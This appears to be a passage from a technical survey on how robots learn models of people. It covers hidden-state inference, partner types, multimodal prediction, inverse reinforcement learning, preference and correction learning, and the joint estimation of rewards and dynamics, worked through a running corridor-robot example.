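Suppose the corridor robot has met two regular visitors ten times each. The first yielded nine times and the second five times. The robot assumes that visitors are either attentive or hurried, in equal numbers, and initially guesses that attentive people yield with probability 0.8 and hurried people with probability 0.4. Under this model, the first visitor is attentive with probability 0.99 and the second with probability 0.12. The robot therefore assigns the attentive group 0.99 × 9 + 0.12 × 5, or about 9.5, yields in 11.1 encounters,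 which raises that group's estimated yielding rate to 0.86. The estimate for hurried people rises to 0.50. The robot then recalculates the visitors' probabilities and the groups' yielding rates until they stop changing.

When the hidden state can change from one moment to the next, this procedure is the Baum-Welch algorithm. The forward quantity f_t(i) is the probability of all observations up to time t together with being in state i at that time. The backward quantity g_t(i) is the probability of all later observations if the state at time t is i. The algorithm calculates them with

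f_{t+1}(j) = O(o_{t+1} | j) Σᵢ f_t(i) T(j | i, a_t)

g_t(i) = Σⱼ T(j | i, a_t) O(o_{t+1} | j) g_{t+1}(j)

The probability that the person moved from state i to state j at time t, given the whole recording, is then

w_t(i, j) = f_t(i) T(j | i, a_t) O(o_{t+1} | j) g_{t+1}(j) / P(all observations)

The new estimate of T(j | i, a) is the sum of w_t(i, j) over the times when the robot took action a, divided by the sum of w_t(i, k) over those times and all next states k. The algorithm updates O in the same way, using the fraction of the time in each state that coincided with each observation. The forward calculation is the belief update that Lauri and colleagues give for planning, apart from the scaling. The backward calculation is possible only because learning happens after the robot has observed what the person did next.

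EM never lowers the likelihood of the data from one round to the next, but it can converge to a poor solution, so researchers run it from many starting points. They must also choose the number of hidden states. Likelihood alone is a poor guide, because an extra state lets the model fit the data at least as well even when the state corresponds to nothing real.

Zheng and colleagues infer the number of states from the data. They recorded four sessions in a driving simulator, tracking markers on the driver's hands and on the steering wheel. The driver turned left and right, answered a phone and pressed a button on a laptop that stood in for the car's instruments. Their model, a beta-process hidden Markov model, sets no limit on the number of states in advance and lets recordings share states. It found six patterns of movement, which a person must then label so that designers can assign rewards.

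The study shows only that this part of the pipeline can work. Zheng and colleagues did not test a learned policy with drivers, and their 73,777 samples did not come from the recordings. Their method also counts transitions between inferred states as if it had observed those states, so their error bound omits mistakes in the inference.

### Types of human partner

A hidden state that stays the same throughout a task can represent what sort of partner the person is. In *Efficient Model Learning for Human-Robot Collaborative Tasks*, Nikolaidis, Gu and colleagues (2014) observe that people may differ in many small preferences but usually follow only a few overall strategies. If so, a robot can learn a model for each strategy and then infer which one a new partner follows, which takes much less data than learning about each person from scratch.

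Their data consisted of sequences in which a human and a robot took turns to act. A type z is a table of probabilities θ_z that one action follows another, so it describes both how the person responds to the robot and what the person wants the robot to do next. A "hard" version of EM assigns each sequence to the single type that makes it most likely, and then re-estimates each table by counting the transitions in its sequences. Nikolaidis and colleagues tried between two and ten types, with 20 random starts for each number, and chose the number with the highest Bayesian information criterion (BIC):

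BIC = log-likelihood − (K / 2) log n

Here n is the number of sequences and K is the number of free parameters, which is k|A|(|A| − 1) for k types and |A| actions. With six actions and 54 sequences, adding a type must raise the log-likelihood by about 60 to be worthwhile.

In the experiment, 18 people placed screws in three positions for a robot to drill. To find out how people wanted the robot to behave, the researchers had them swap roles with it, and each person gave three demonstrations of drilling while the robot placed the screws. Nikolaidis and colleagues left out each participant in turn, learned the types from the other 17, and assigned the omitted person to one of them. They found two types every time. "Safe" partners wanted all the screws in place before drilling began, while "efficient" partners wanted each screw drilled immediately. The assignments agreed with an expert's labels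 96.5% of the time, though they acknowledge that the two types were clearly separated.

They then learned a reward function for each type by inverse reinforcement learning and computed a policy with the type as the hidden variable. In simulated runs, as the person placed screws at random more often, the policy's reward held up, while the reward fell for cross-training, an earlier method that learned from the one partner's demonstrations. Reasoning about types probably helped because the robot could draw on what other people of the same type had done in situations that this partner had never demonstrated.

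In *Efficient Model Learning from Joint-Action Demonstrations for Human-Robot Collaborative Tasks* (2015), Nikolaidis, Ramakrishnan and colleagues tested the approach more fully with people. An industrial robot held a box while a person refinished its surface from one of four positions. The researchers found four types in demonstrations by 15 people, this time adding types until another no longer made the groups much tighter. Another 36 people worked with the robot in three ways: telling it how to move, letting it use types and rewards specified by an expert, and letting it use types and rewards it had learned. The analysis covers 30 of these people.

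Participants felt that the robot anticipated their actions more in both automatic conditions than when they gave it commands. They also rated it as more responsive with the learned model than with the expert's. Nikolaidis and colleagues think this is because the expert grouped people by where they ended up, while the algorithm used the whole sequence of actions. The task took 103 seconds on average with the learned model, 111 with the expert's and 107 with commands, but these differences were not statistically significant. When the researchers later looked at each position separately, they found that the learned model was faster than commands at two positions and slower at a third, where a few simple movements were enough.

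In the box task, researchers manually set the probabilities that link a person's hand movements to their type, rather than learning them from data. The approach also has no type for someone whose strategy was missing from the demonstrations. Nikolaidis and colleagues suggest that a robot could start with the closest type and refine it as it learns more about the person, but they left that for future work.

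### Predicting more than one likely response

Even when a person's type is known, they may respond to the same action in very different ways. Someone facing the corridor robot may step half a metre to the left or half a metre to the right. If both are equally likely, the average is no step, and a model with a single Gaussian would predict that the person is most likely to be straight ahead, where nobody goes. The same problem arises when two drivers have to swap lanes, because either may go first.

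For *Multimodal Probabilistic Model-Based Planning for Human-Robot Interaction* (2017), Schmerling, Leung and colleagues recorded 1,105 trials in which 19 pairs of people in a driving simulator swapped lanes within 135 metres without talking. When both cars started at the same speed, the driver in the left lane went first in 38% of trials. Each moment of a trial can serve as a separate prediction problem, so the recordings supplied about 77,000 training examples, though many of these overlap.

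The predictor is a conditional variational autoencoder, a neural network that explains variation in its output with a hidden variable z. Given the history of the encounter and the robot's candidate plan, which together make up x, it predicts the person's next 15 actions y, covering 1.5 seconds:

p(y | x) = Σ_z p(z | x) p(y | x, z)

Each value of z corresponds to a different kind of response, such as speeding up or braking. Within each kind, the network predicts actions one at a time, each based on the earlier ones, so it can also represent uncertainty about when a driver will brake. During training, Schmerling and colleagues fed the network its own previous prediction instead of the true action 10% of the time, to stop errors from building up.

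The planner considers 4,096 possible action sequences for the robot and samples 16 human responses to each. It then samples 1,024 responses to each of the 32 most promising sequences, picks the sequence with the lowest average cost, and plans again 0.3 seconds later. In trials with human drivers, the robot sometimes edged towards the lane divider because it predicted that the person would yield, and braked if the person kept accelerating. Schmerling and colleagues present these as examples and report no success rates, arguing that good behaviour in this task is almost impossible to measure reliably. On held-out recordings, adding z improved the predictions only slightly.

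The robot can also be wrong about how its plan affects the person's response. In the recordings, one driver may have braked because the other was already starting to speed up. The predictor learns that the two go together, so the planner may treat braking as a way to make someone speed up. Including the history of the encounter reduces this error but may not remove it. The predictor also represents how much drivers vary, but not uncertainty about the model itself. Schmerling and colleagues acknowledge that the robot is "essentially blind to what it has not seen in the data".

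### A human model from ten trials per task

Dash, Kaura and colleagues (2026) used much less data in *Anticipate, Adapt, Act*. Their robot helps someone cook and clean in a simulated home, and tries to prevent or prepare for accidents such as a dropped glass. A large language model predicts which tasks will come next, and a probabilistic planner chooses the robot's actions. The planner needs transition probabilities for the person's actions. Dash and colleagues estimated these probabilities from 10 simulated trials of each of 11 household tasks and refined them in later trials.

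The toast-making example uses a probability of 0.8 that the person walks to the kitchen, 0.625 that someone in the kitchen picks up the bread, and 0.6 that someone holding the bread puts it in the toaster. These probabilities match counts of 8 out of 10, 5 out of 8 and 3 out of 5. If they came from those counts, the 0.8 estimate rests on the same amount of evidence as the corridor robot's, and with a uniform prior there is a 95% chance that the true value lies between 0.48 and 0.94. For the 0.6 estimate, the range is 0.22 to 0.88. The planner uses each estimate as a single number, so it treats a probability based on five cases the same as one based on five thousand.

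The full system still performed much better than the alternatives in simulation. It finished 80% to 88% of attempts at each of five combined tasks, compared with 55% to 60% for the planner without the human model and 10% to 30% for a language model alone. But the planner without the human model also lacked the rewards for preventing and preparing for accidents, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the learned probabilities. The full system averaged 10.6 failures in 30 runs, slightly fewer than the other planner's 12.2, though on one task it had more. The largest difference was in recovery. The full system recovered from 41 of its 53 failures and the other planner from 2 of 61. This difference may be due more to a reward for keeping a mop nearby than to accurate predictions of the person. The person was also simulated, with random errors that the researchers had added, so the results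 do not show whether ten trials would be enough to model a real person.

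## Learning the reward function with a transition model in hand

A robot that can predict the results of its actions still needs a reward function to choose between them. People can provide evidence about that function by demonstrating the task, comparing two ways of doing it, or correcting the robot as it works. Demonstrations are hard to interpret without a transition model, because the robot can infer what someone wants from an action only if it knows what the action was likely to cause.

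In *A survey of inverse reinforcement learning*, Arora and Doshi (2021) list fully known transition probabilities among the inputs of classical IRL, along with the states, the actions and a finite set of demonstrations. The reward function is often a weighted sum of features, r(s, a) = θᵀφ(s, a), where φ might include the distance to a person and θ holds the unknown weights. Arora and Doshi warn that many reward functions, including one that is zero everywhere, fit the same behaviour, so a method needs some further assumption to choose among them.

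### Maximum causal entropy IRL

Ziebart and colleagues (2008) proposed maximum entropy IRL, which looks for the explanation of the demonstrations that assumes the least. *When Demonstrations Meet Generative World Models* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses the causal version, which assumes that the person maximises the expected discounted sum of reward and entropy. Entropy measures how evenly the person spreads their choices over the available actions. "Causal" means that each choice depends only on the state reached so far, not on chance events still to come.

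The derivation starts from the value of an action, which has the same form as in Bellman's equation:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ T(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

In each state, the person picks the probabilities π(a | s) that maximise

Σₐ π(a | s) [ Q(s, a) − log π(a | s) ]

while summing to one. At the maximum, moving a little probability from one action to another gains nothing, so Q(s, a) − log π(a | s) must be the same for every action. That common value is V(s), which gives

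π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s))

V(s) = log Σₐ exp(Q(s, a))

These are the soft value equations, called soft because the logarithm of a sum of exponentials is a smoothed maximum. The policy is the Boltzmann choice model with β = 1. The values assume that the person will also choose this way at every later step, whereas Bellman's equation assumes perfect choices from then on. A program can solve the equations by starting with any V and applying them repeatedly until V stops changing.

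The next step is the likelihood of the demonstrations. The logarithm of the probability of one demonstrated action is

log π(a_t | s_t) = r(s_t, a_t) + γ E[V(s_{t+1})] − V(s_t)

Weight each step by γᵗ and add them up. The value of each later state then appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and on average the two cancel, which leaves

L(θ) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ r(s_t, a_t) over the demonstrations ] − E[ V(s_0) ]

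A reward function therefore scores well if it gives the demonstrations a high total reward compared with what was achievable from the start. The cancellation is exact only if the demonstrations follow the same transition model that the robot used to compute V.

To improve θ, the robot needs the gradient. Differentiating V(s) gives the average gradient of Q(s, a) under π, and doing the same for every later state gives the expected gradient of all rewards along a path that follows π. With a linear reward function, the gradient of r is just φ, so

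∇L(θ) = (discounted feature counts in the demonstrations) − (discounted feature counts expected under π)

If the demonstrator kept further from people than the current model predicts, the algorithm increases the weight on distance. Learning stops when the demonstrated and predicted feature counts match.

Suppose an operator drives the corridor robot by remote control. She knows that p = 0.8, and she passes 88 times in 100. Passing is worth 8 − 0.2c to her and waiting is worth 2, so at temperature 1 (β = 1) the log-odds of passing are 6 − 0.2c. The observed log-odds are log(88/12), or about 2, so c is about 20.

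Following the gradient gives the same answer by comparing expected blockages. Her 88 passes would produce 17.6 blockages on average. With a first guess of c = 10, the model predicts 98 passes and 19.6 blockages, which is too many, so c rises. At c = 30, it predicts 50 passes and 10 blockages, which is too few, so c falls.

With 100 decisions, the standard error of c is about 1.5. The assumed β affects the estimate more. The same decisions give c = 25 if β is 2, meaning the operator chooses more consistently than the robot assumes, and c = 10 if β is 0.5.

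The method is demanding because the person must be able to carry out the task, often with unfamiliar controls, and choose well enough for their actions to reflect what they want.

### Bayesian IRL

With few demonstrations, a single best estimate of c can be misleading. Bayesian IRL, which Ramachandran and Amir introduced in 2007, instead updates a distribution over reward functions, as in the version that Dragan describes:

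P(θ | demonstrations) ∝ P(θ) × Πₜ π_θ(a_t | s_t)

Here P(θ) is the prior, and π_θ is the policy that the soft value equations give for θ.

Suppose the robot considers c = 10, 20 and 30 equally likely and sees the operator pass nine times in ten. The probability of a single pass is 0.98 if c is 10, 0.88 if c is 20 and 0.5 if c is 30. After the ten decisions, the robot assigns these values of c probabilities of 0.28, 0.70 and 0.02, with a mean of about 17.4. In another corridor, where the robot knows that p is 0.7, the expected reward is about 1.8 for passing and 2 for waiting. The robot should wait, although there is a 28% chance that c is 10 and passing is better. If a wrong guess would have serious consequences, the robot can use that 28% chance to decide whether to ask for more demonstrations.

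The person's job is the same as before, but the robot can learn from a few examples. The designers have the extra work of choosing a prior, and the computer has to solve the soft value equations again for each candidate reward function.

### Learning from comparisons

Someone who cannot drive a robot can still say which of two recordings they prefer. The Bradley-Terry model turns such answers into a reward function. If R(A) and R(B) are the total rewards of the two recordings, then

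P(A preferred to B) = exp(R(A)) / [ exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B)) ]

Training adjusts the reward function to minimise −Σ log P(the recording that the person preferred).

In the corridor, one recording might show three smooth passes and a blockage, for a total of 30 − c, and another might show four waits, for a total of 8. A person prefers the first with probability 0.88 if c is 20, and with probability 0.12 if c is 24, so asking which one they prefer is a good way to distinguish the two values. In the operator's driving, the same change in c only lowers the rate of passing from 88% to 77%, because she risks a blockage in only a fifth of her passes. Comparing a single wait with a single blockage would be nearly useless, since almost everyone would prefer the wait whether c was 5 or 50.

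The formula does not contain p. A person who judges finished recordings has seen whether the other party yielded, so the robot can interpret the answer without a transition model. This assumes that people judge what happened and do not excuse bad luck. The robot still needs the transition model to plan with the reward function, and perhaps to produce the recordings. The person only has to watch and choose, but each answer provides at most one bit of information, so the robot may need hundreds of answers.

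### Learning from physical corrections

When a robot arm is already moving, the simplest feedback is to push it. Losey and O'Malley (2018), in *Including Uncertainty when Learning from Human Corrections*, consider an arm that carries coffee past a laptop and a table. The arm follows the trajectory it currently thinks best, and the person moves it to a better one. An established method then updates the weights by

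θ_new = θ + α [ φ(corrected trajectory) − φ(robot's trajectory) ]

where α is a fixed learning rate. This resembles the IRL gradient, with the robot's own trajectory in place of the expected one. But the robot keeps only the estimate. If a push away from the laptop also takes the arm away from the table, the robot learns to avoid both and has no record that the evidence about the table is weak.

Losey and O'Malley replace α with the gain matrix K of a Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking a quantity through noisy measurements. The filter also keeps a covariance matrix P, which measures the uncertainty in the weights:

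K = (P + M) Hᵀ [ H (P + M) Hᵀ + N ]⁻¹

P_new = (I − KH)(P + M)

M accounts for changes in the person's preferences between corrections, and N accounts for clumsy pushing. H measures how much the features of the best trajectory would change if the weights changed, so the robot needs its transition model and planner to compute H.

For a single weight on the clearance that the corridor robot leaves, with P = 1, M = 0, N = 0.25 and H = 0.5, K is 1. If the person pushes the robot so that the clearance feature rises from 0.4 to 0.7, the weight rises by 0.3 and its variance falls from 1 to 0.5. If the corridor is so narrow that the robot could not move aside at any weight, H is 0 and the robot learns nothing. P_new does not depend on which correction the person makes, so the robot can work out in advance where a correction would be most informative. After learning, it can also plan cautiously around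 the preferences it is still unsure of.

Losey and O'Malley tested this in 48 simulated environments with two unknown weights. The filter learned faster than the fixed-rate method, and choosing informative environments helped most when the robot already knew one weight well. The filter assumes that people aim for their ideal trajectory and miss at random. The simulated users instead moved only the worst point of the trajectory, so the method tolerated one realistic violation of its assumptions. The test did not include real people. A correction does not have to be a good demonstration, but someone must be within reach of the robot and willing to push it.

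### Learning the transition model first

When nobody can supply the transition model, a robot can learn it from recordings, hold it fixed, and then learn the reward function. One advantage is that people can judge behaviour simulated in the learned model, without having to stand in front of a robot that hasn't yet learned to avoid hitting them.

ReQueST, which Reddy and colleagues introduced in 2020, fits a transition model to recordings without rewards, then searches that model for trajectories whose labels would be informative. A person labels each state as good, neutral or unsafe, the program retrains its reward model, and the search begins again. In *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026) ran ReQueST on a simulated car-racing task. Their best ReQueST model needed 3,675 labels, or about 102 minutes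 of a person's attention. The person also had to wait about four hours while the computer searched for 75 trajectories, at over three minutes each.

Asking people to compare pairs of trajectories reduces the labelling. Liu, Datta and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Using Learned Dynamics Models*, present MoP-RL, which draws these pairs from the action sequences the planner generates. The planner improves its sequences over several rounds, so early and late ones differ widely. MoP-RL simulates them in the learned model and uses an ensemble of reward models to pick the pairs whose comparisons should be most informative. It can also start from a few imperfect demonstrations by training a policy to copy them, running that policy in the learned model with different amounts of random action, and ranking the less random runs higher.

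With 60 comparisons in a simple maze, MoP-RL reached the goal every time after 30 training runs, or after 18 if it also had two demonstrations. PEBBLE, which learns from preferences without a transition model, needed 200 runs. In a maze observed only as images, MoP-RL succeeded in 69% of runs with ten demonstrations and 25% without any, while PEBBLE never succeeded. In a simulated task where a robot scratches an itch on a person's arm, MoP-RL averaged a reward of −26.9 after eight training runs, while PEBBLE averaged −46.1 after 100.

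These counts exclude the data for the first step. MoP-RL used 1,000 trajectories to learn the simple maze's dynamics, while PEBBLE used 150 for its initial exploration. For one user, PEBBLE therefore needed 350 trajectories in total and MoP-RL needed 1,030. If both methods reuse their initial data, MoP-RL needs less data in total from the sixth user onwards, which supports Liu and colleagues' argument that one transition model should serve many people. Their evidence on preferences is weaker, because a program answered all the questions without mistakes.

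Kazantzidis and colleagues used real people for their own method, DROPJ. It fits a world model to recorded driving, and a user then drives inside the model for a few minutes, deliberately making some mistakes. The user then views pairs of short clips from these drives and judges whether each is safe. If both are, the user picks the better one. A planner then uses the world model and the learned reward function to drive the car.

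The safety answers, which Kazantzidis and colleagues call justifications, change the label μ in the training loss:

−Σ [ μ log P(first preferred) + (1 − μ) log P(second preferred) ]

If only the first clip is safe, μ is 1. If both are safe and the person prefers the first, μ is 0.75. The loss for a single pair is lowest when the predicted probability equals μ, so the best reward difference for an ordinary preference is log 3, or about 1.1. For a safety judgement, the loss keeps falling as the difference grows. That explains why the car should put safety first, but it also means the designers decide the trade-off when they choose 0.75. When both clips are unsafe, μ is 0.5, so the person cannot say that one crash was worse than the other.

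After 500 questions, which took 66 minutes, the car spent significantly less time on the grass than with preferences alone. It also drove more slowly through bends and earned less reward than with a version that allowed ties but no justifications. When trained on a second person's answers, the car earned a similar reward and stayed off the grass in all ten trials. The two people disagreed on 2% of the safety-related questions that both answered and 23% of the others. Performance collapsed when the researchers corrupted more than 15% of the safety-related answers.

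A harder version of the task added potholes and other cars, each with its own label weight. Lowering the weight for collisions with other cars also made the car hit more potholes, because the collisions pushed it into them. Designers who set these weights one at a time can miss how the transition model links one kind of event to another.

### Penalising what the model does not know

Demonstrations pose a further problem for the two-step route. To compute V, the robot has to predict what would have happened after actions the demonstrator did not take, and the learned model may be badly wrong about those. If the model wrongly predicts a great result for one of these actions, not taking it looks like a mistake, and IRL distorts the reward function to explain the demonstrator's choice.

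Zeng and colleagues deal with this by optimising at two levels. At the lower level, they compute the policy that maximises

r(s, a) + U(s, a) + entropy

in the learned transition model, where U is a penalty that grows with the model's uncertainty. At the upper level, they adjust the reward function to make the demonstrations as likely as possible under that policy. Solving the lower level afresh for every reward function would take too long, so the program alternates between improving the policy a little and updating the reward a little.

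They also bound the damage from an imperfect model T̂. The true likelihood differs from the one their program maximises by at most

[γ C / (1 − γ)] × E[ Σₛ′ | T(s′ | s, a) − T̂(s′ | s, a) | ]

where C is a constant that depends on the size of the rewards and penalties, and the average runs over the states and actions that the demonstrator visits. This is encouraging, because the data need not cover everything that could happen. But γ/(1 − γ) is 9 when γ is 0.9 and 99 when γ is 0.99, so the same model error can do far more harm when distant rewards matter.

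The experiments used three simulated walking or hopping bodies, three sets of transition recordings for each, and 5,000 expert demonstrations. The method earned the most reward in six of the nine combinations. For the half-cheetah, a two-legged runner, it reached 92% of the expert's reward when the recordings covered expert behaviour well, and 63% when they were of middling quality. It lost on all three sets for the hopper. Zeng and colleagues call these gaps small, which is fair for two of them, but in the third their method reached 70% of the expert's reward and an imitation method reached 87%.

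None of these tasks involves people, and the penalty should be chosen carefully when people are present. Zeng and colleagues build on an earlier planning method in which U is the largest amount of noise that any network in an ensemble predicts. A planner with that penalty would avoid people whose behaviour varies randomly, even if its estimate of that variation were exact.

The penalty also affects the reward function the robot infers. Suppose the corridor robot subtracts 1 from the value of passing because it has few recordings of passes. To explain the operator's 88 passes, it now needs 5 − 0.2c to equal 2, which gives c = 15. The operator knew p and had no reason to apply the penalty. The lower c offsets the penalty as long as the robot plans with both. If the robot later removed the penalty but kept the same reward function, it would pass too readily.

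### Carrying a clothes hanger together

In physical collaboration, the person's reward function can become part of the robot's transition model. *Simultaneously learning intentions and preferences during physical human-robot cooperation* (van der Spaa, Kober and Gienger, 2024) takes this approach in a task where a person and a Franka Emika Panda arm move a clothes hanger between three hanging points. The robot has a model of the task's simple physics, such as that the hanger moves only if both are holding it, but must learn which point the person is aiming for and whether they like to lower, turn or shift the hanger first.

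After each move, the robot takes one maximum entropy IRL step to update the person's reward weights, treating the point where the hanger ended up as the person's goal g. It solves for the person's policy π_H and inserts that into the known joint dynamics:

T_R(s′ | s, g, a_R) = Σ π_H(a_H | s, g) T(s′ | s, a_R, a_H), summed over the person's actions a_H

Model-based reinforcement learning then computes the robot's own policy from T_R. During the next move, the robot infers the goal from the person's actions. Its separate reward function gives a penalty of 1 for an action that the person counteracts and 0.33 for staying passive when it could have helped. Looking one step ahead, the robot should therefore act only if it is more than about two-thirds sure that the person won't counteract the action.

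Twenty-four people, aged 19 to 77, made nine moves with this learner and nine with an imitator that repeated whatever it had last seen from the same starting point. Half started with the learner and half with the imitator. The learner chose more correct actions in most moves, but the imitator did better when the person repeated an earlier move. Participants found the task easier with the learner (p = 0.006) and felt that it supported where they wanted to go (p = 0.007). They also reported that it understood their preferences better and that they trusted it more, but the evidence for these two results is weaker because their p-values were just above 0.03 and there were twelve separate questions.

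The learner did not measurably reduce physical effort. The forces on the arm tended to rise when the robot was more active, even if it was moving the right way. Van der Spaa and colleagues suggest that people found its straight-line movements unnatural, and several seemed to want it to go faster.

A plain maximum entropy IRL agent that did not model the person separately chose more wrong actions than the learner. However, it was scored on recordings made with the learner, so the participants could not respond to its actions.

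A gap in the transition model can lead the robot to infer a false preference. On one route in the study, people found it physically very hard to move the arm in the straight line that the model allowed, so they went through another point first. Because the model didn't include this difficulty, the robot attributed the detour to what people wanted and partly unlearned their preference for moving directly towards the goal.

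### When two steps are enough

The corridor operator's record shows how large such errors can be. She passes 88 times in 100 because she knows that p is 0.8, but the robot has to interpret her choices using its own estimate of p:

| Robot's estimate of p | Inferred c | Smallest p at which the robot will pass |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 10 | 0.60 |
| 0.75 | 14 | 0.67 |
| 0.80 | 20 | 0.73 |
| 0.90 | 50 | 0.87 |

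In the operator's corridor, the errors cancel. Each row reproduces her choices exactly, so checking the robot against her record would not expose them. They matter when the robot uses the reward function elsewhere. Suppose it inferred c = 10 and now works in a corridor where it correctly estimates p at 0.7. It passes, expecting a reward of 4, but gets 1 on average, when waiting would have given it 2.

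Near p = 0.8, an error of 0.01 in p shifts c by about 1.5, as much as the standard error from the operator's 100 decisions. The robot would need to observe about 1,600 meetings to estimate p that precisely. Until then, collecting more demonstrations would only slightly improve the estimate of c.

When people teach the reward function through comparisons, errors in the transition model can spoil the clips they compare and the final plan, though they do not enter the Bradley-Terry formula. Kazantzidis and colleagues tested this by cutting the number of recordings used to train their world model from 600 to 25 and then to 10. With 25, the model could barely reproduce a bend, yet DROPJ's driving hardly got worse, probably because people could still teach it to stay on the road. With 10, the planner could no longer drive properly. Even with the model trained on all 600, people skipped some comparisons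 because the clips contained things that made no sense.

Learning the transition model first and the reward function second is a reasonable choice when the robot can measure the dynamics separately and well, for example when it is modeling the physics of its own arm or has a long log of how people respond to it. The recordings used to fit the model should cover the demonstrator's actions as well as the actions the robot will take later. The demonstrator's expectations about what their actions will do must also match the model, or the robot will misread good demonstrations even if its model is right.

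The approach is weakest when the demonstrations are the only source of transition data. If the robot has to estimate p from the operator's 88 passes alone, the standard error of p is about 0.04, which adds an error of roughly 6 to c. Her decisions to pass are also evidence that she believed people would yield, but a robot that fixes p before considering those decisions cannot use that evidence.

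## Learning rewards and transitions together from demonstrations

The corridor operator's choice to pass 88 times in 100 is evidence about p as well as c. If the designers already know that a blockage costs between 15 and 25, her choices make sense only if p is roughly between 0.76 and 0.83. The outcomes of her 88 passes are less informative, since alone they give a 95% range for p of about 0.72 to 0.88.

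*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics* (Herman, Gindele and colleagues, 2016) presents a method that fits the reward function and the transition model at the same time, using only demonstrations.

### What choices reveal about transitions

A demonstrator's choices can provide evidence about the outcomes of actions she never takes. Suppose the building has a second corridor, where the operator meets 100 people and waits every time, so the robot has no record of what people there do when a robot tries to pass. If c is 20 and she follows the Boltzmann choice model with β = 1, the robot can still be 95% confident that p is below about 0.62, because with a higher p she would probably have passed at least once.

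The same reasoning can prevent the robot from misreading what someone wants. In his doctoral thesis, *Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics in Inverse Reinforcement Learning Problems*, Herman (2020) describes a user who shows a household robot how to reach a couch. The user goes around the carpet because the robot is slow on it. If the robot assumes that it moves equally fast everywhere, it will conclude that the user likes to stay close to the walls and windows. It can also consider the correct explanation, that the carpet slows it down, if it treats its speed there as unknown.

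The robot may still not know which explanation is right. Herman illustrates this with an agent that starts in state 1 and can choose action a or action b. Action a moves it to state 2 with probability 2/3 and otherwise leaves it in state 1. The agent can never return from state 2. An expert always chooses a, so the robot has no data on b.

If the expert prefers state 2, b must be less likely than a to lead there. If the expert prefers state 1, b must be more likely than a to lead to state 2, and the expert chooses a to stay put. Both explanations fit equally well, but in an informal survey, most people assumed the expert preferred state 2.

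Herman tested a two-step method and the joint method on 5,000 sets of demonstrations. The two-step method lacked data on b, so it gave b an even chance of leading to state 2. It found only the explanation that most people had assumed. The joint method found either explanation, depending on the run. A single run doesn't reveal that there is another explanation, but an engineer who runs the method many times can find both and ask someone which is correct.

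### Three sets of parameters

Herman and colleagues distinguish between what the expert believes about transitions and what really happens. Their model has three sets of parameters:

- θ_R contains the weights of the reward function r.
- θ_B determines the transition model B(s′ | s, a) that the expert believes in.
- θ_T determines the real transition model T(s′ | s, a).

The probability of the demonstrations is a product over all of them and over every step t in each:

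P(demonstrations | θ) = Π P(s₀) Πₜ π(a_t | s_t; θ_R, θ_B) T(s_{t+1} | s_t, a_t; θ_T)

The policy π comes from solving the soft value equations with r and B, because the expert plans with the transitions they believe in. T appears separately because the real world determines what happens after each action. Taking logarithms, and dropping the starting states because they do not depend on θ, leaves

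L(θ) = Σ [ log π(a_t | s_t; θ_R, θ_B) + log T(s_{t+1} | s_t, a_t; θ_T) ]

If B and T have separate parameters, the two parts of this sum share none, so the robot learns T only from the recorded transitions and uses the expert's choices only to learn r and B. The choices can improve the robot's own transition model only if B and T are linked. In their experiments, Herman and colleagues assumed that the expert knew the real dynamics, so θ_B and θ_T were the same. That assumption fits an operator who knows her building, but it would mislead the robot if she were wrong about how people or the robot behave.

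### The gradient

To improve θ, the algorithm needs to know how a small change in each parameter θᵢ would alter the probability of each demonstrated action. Since log π(a | s) = Q(s, a) − V(s), and V(s) is the logarithm of the sum of exp(Q) over the actions,

∂ log π(a | s)/∂θᵢ = ∂Q(s, a)/∂θᵢ − Σₐ′ π(a′ | s) ∂Q(s, a′)/∂θᵢ

A change therefore makes an action more likely if it raises that action's value by more than it raises the average value of the actions available. The derivative of Q follows from the soft value equations:

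∂Q(s, a)/∂θᵢ = ∂r(s, a)/∂θᵢ

 + γ Σₛ′ [∂B(s′ | s, a)/∂θᵢ] V(s′)

 + γ Σₛ′ B(s′ | s, a) Σₐ′ π(a′ | s′) ∂Q(s′, a′)/∂θᵢ

The first line is the direct effect of changing θᵢ on the reward. The second line, which ordinary IRL doesn't have, is positive if the change makes the expert expect to reach more valuable states. The third line carries both effects back from later steps to earlier ones. If θᵢ is a reward weight, the second line is zero and the formula gives the expected feature counts of maximum causal entropy IRL. If θᵢ belongs to the transition model, the first line is zero.

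In the corridor, suppose the robot's current guesses are p = 0.75 and c = 20. It expects the operator to pass 62 times in 100, but she passed 88 times. Increasing p raises the value of passing by 30 times the increase, and lowering c raises it by a quarter of the reduction. A gradient step therefore raises p and lowers c, because either change would bring the predicted number of passes closer to 88. The recorded outcomes then help determine how much of the adjustment should go to p.

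### The algorithm and its cost

The algorithm repeats the same few calculations:

1. Count the recorded transitions, with a uniform prior, to get an initial transition model, and choose initial reward weights.
2. Solve the soft value equations for Q and V.
3. Calculate the policy π from Q.
4. Solve for the derivatives of Q with respect to every parameter.
5. Add up the gradient over the demonstrations, including the gradient of log T, and take a small step in that direction.
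6. Return to the second step, and stop when the parameters have almost stopped changing.

The derivatives satisfy a system of linear equations with one unknown for each state, action and parameter. According to Herman and colleagues, solving it directly takes O(N(|S||A|)³) time, where N is the number of parameters, |S| the number of states and |A| the number of actions. The program can instead start with any values for the derivatives and apply the formula above in repeated sweeps, each taking O(N(|S||A|)²) time. Herman and colleagues prove that the sweeps converge, because each one multiplies the largest error by at most γ. The program can also start from the derivatives it found before the last parameter change, which are usually close to the new ones.

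For a problem with 400 states, five actions and 47 parameters, solving the equations directly takes on the order of 4 × 10¹¹ operations, against 2 × 10⁸ for one sweep of the iterative method. With γ = 0.99, reducing the error to a hundredth of its initial size may take about 460 sweeps, so iterating saves much less work than the figure for one sweep implies. A well-written program can reduce both counts. The direct method needs only one matrix factorisation, because the equations for all parameters share the same matrix, and a sweep can skip most of the terms if each action leads to only a few states. But the method still has to list every state, which rules out camera images and joint angles.

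### Finding a way across a satellite image

Herman and colleagues tested the method on a navigation task using a satellite image divided into a 20 by 20 grid. In each cell, the agent can try to move in one of four directions or stay, and staying always succeeds. On open ground, a move succeeds with probability 0.8, and the agent slips to the left or right with probability 0.1 each. In forest, a move succeeds with probability 0.3. Otherwise the agent stays put or ends up in one of the other three neighbouring cells, with equal probability. The agent must choose between short routes through the forest and longer but more reliable ones around it.

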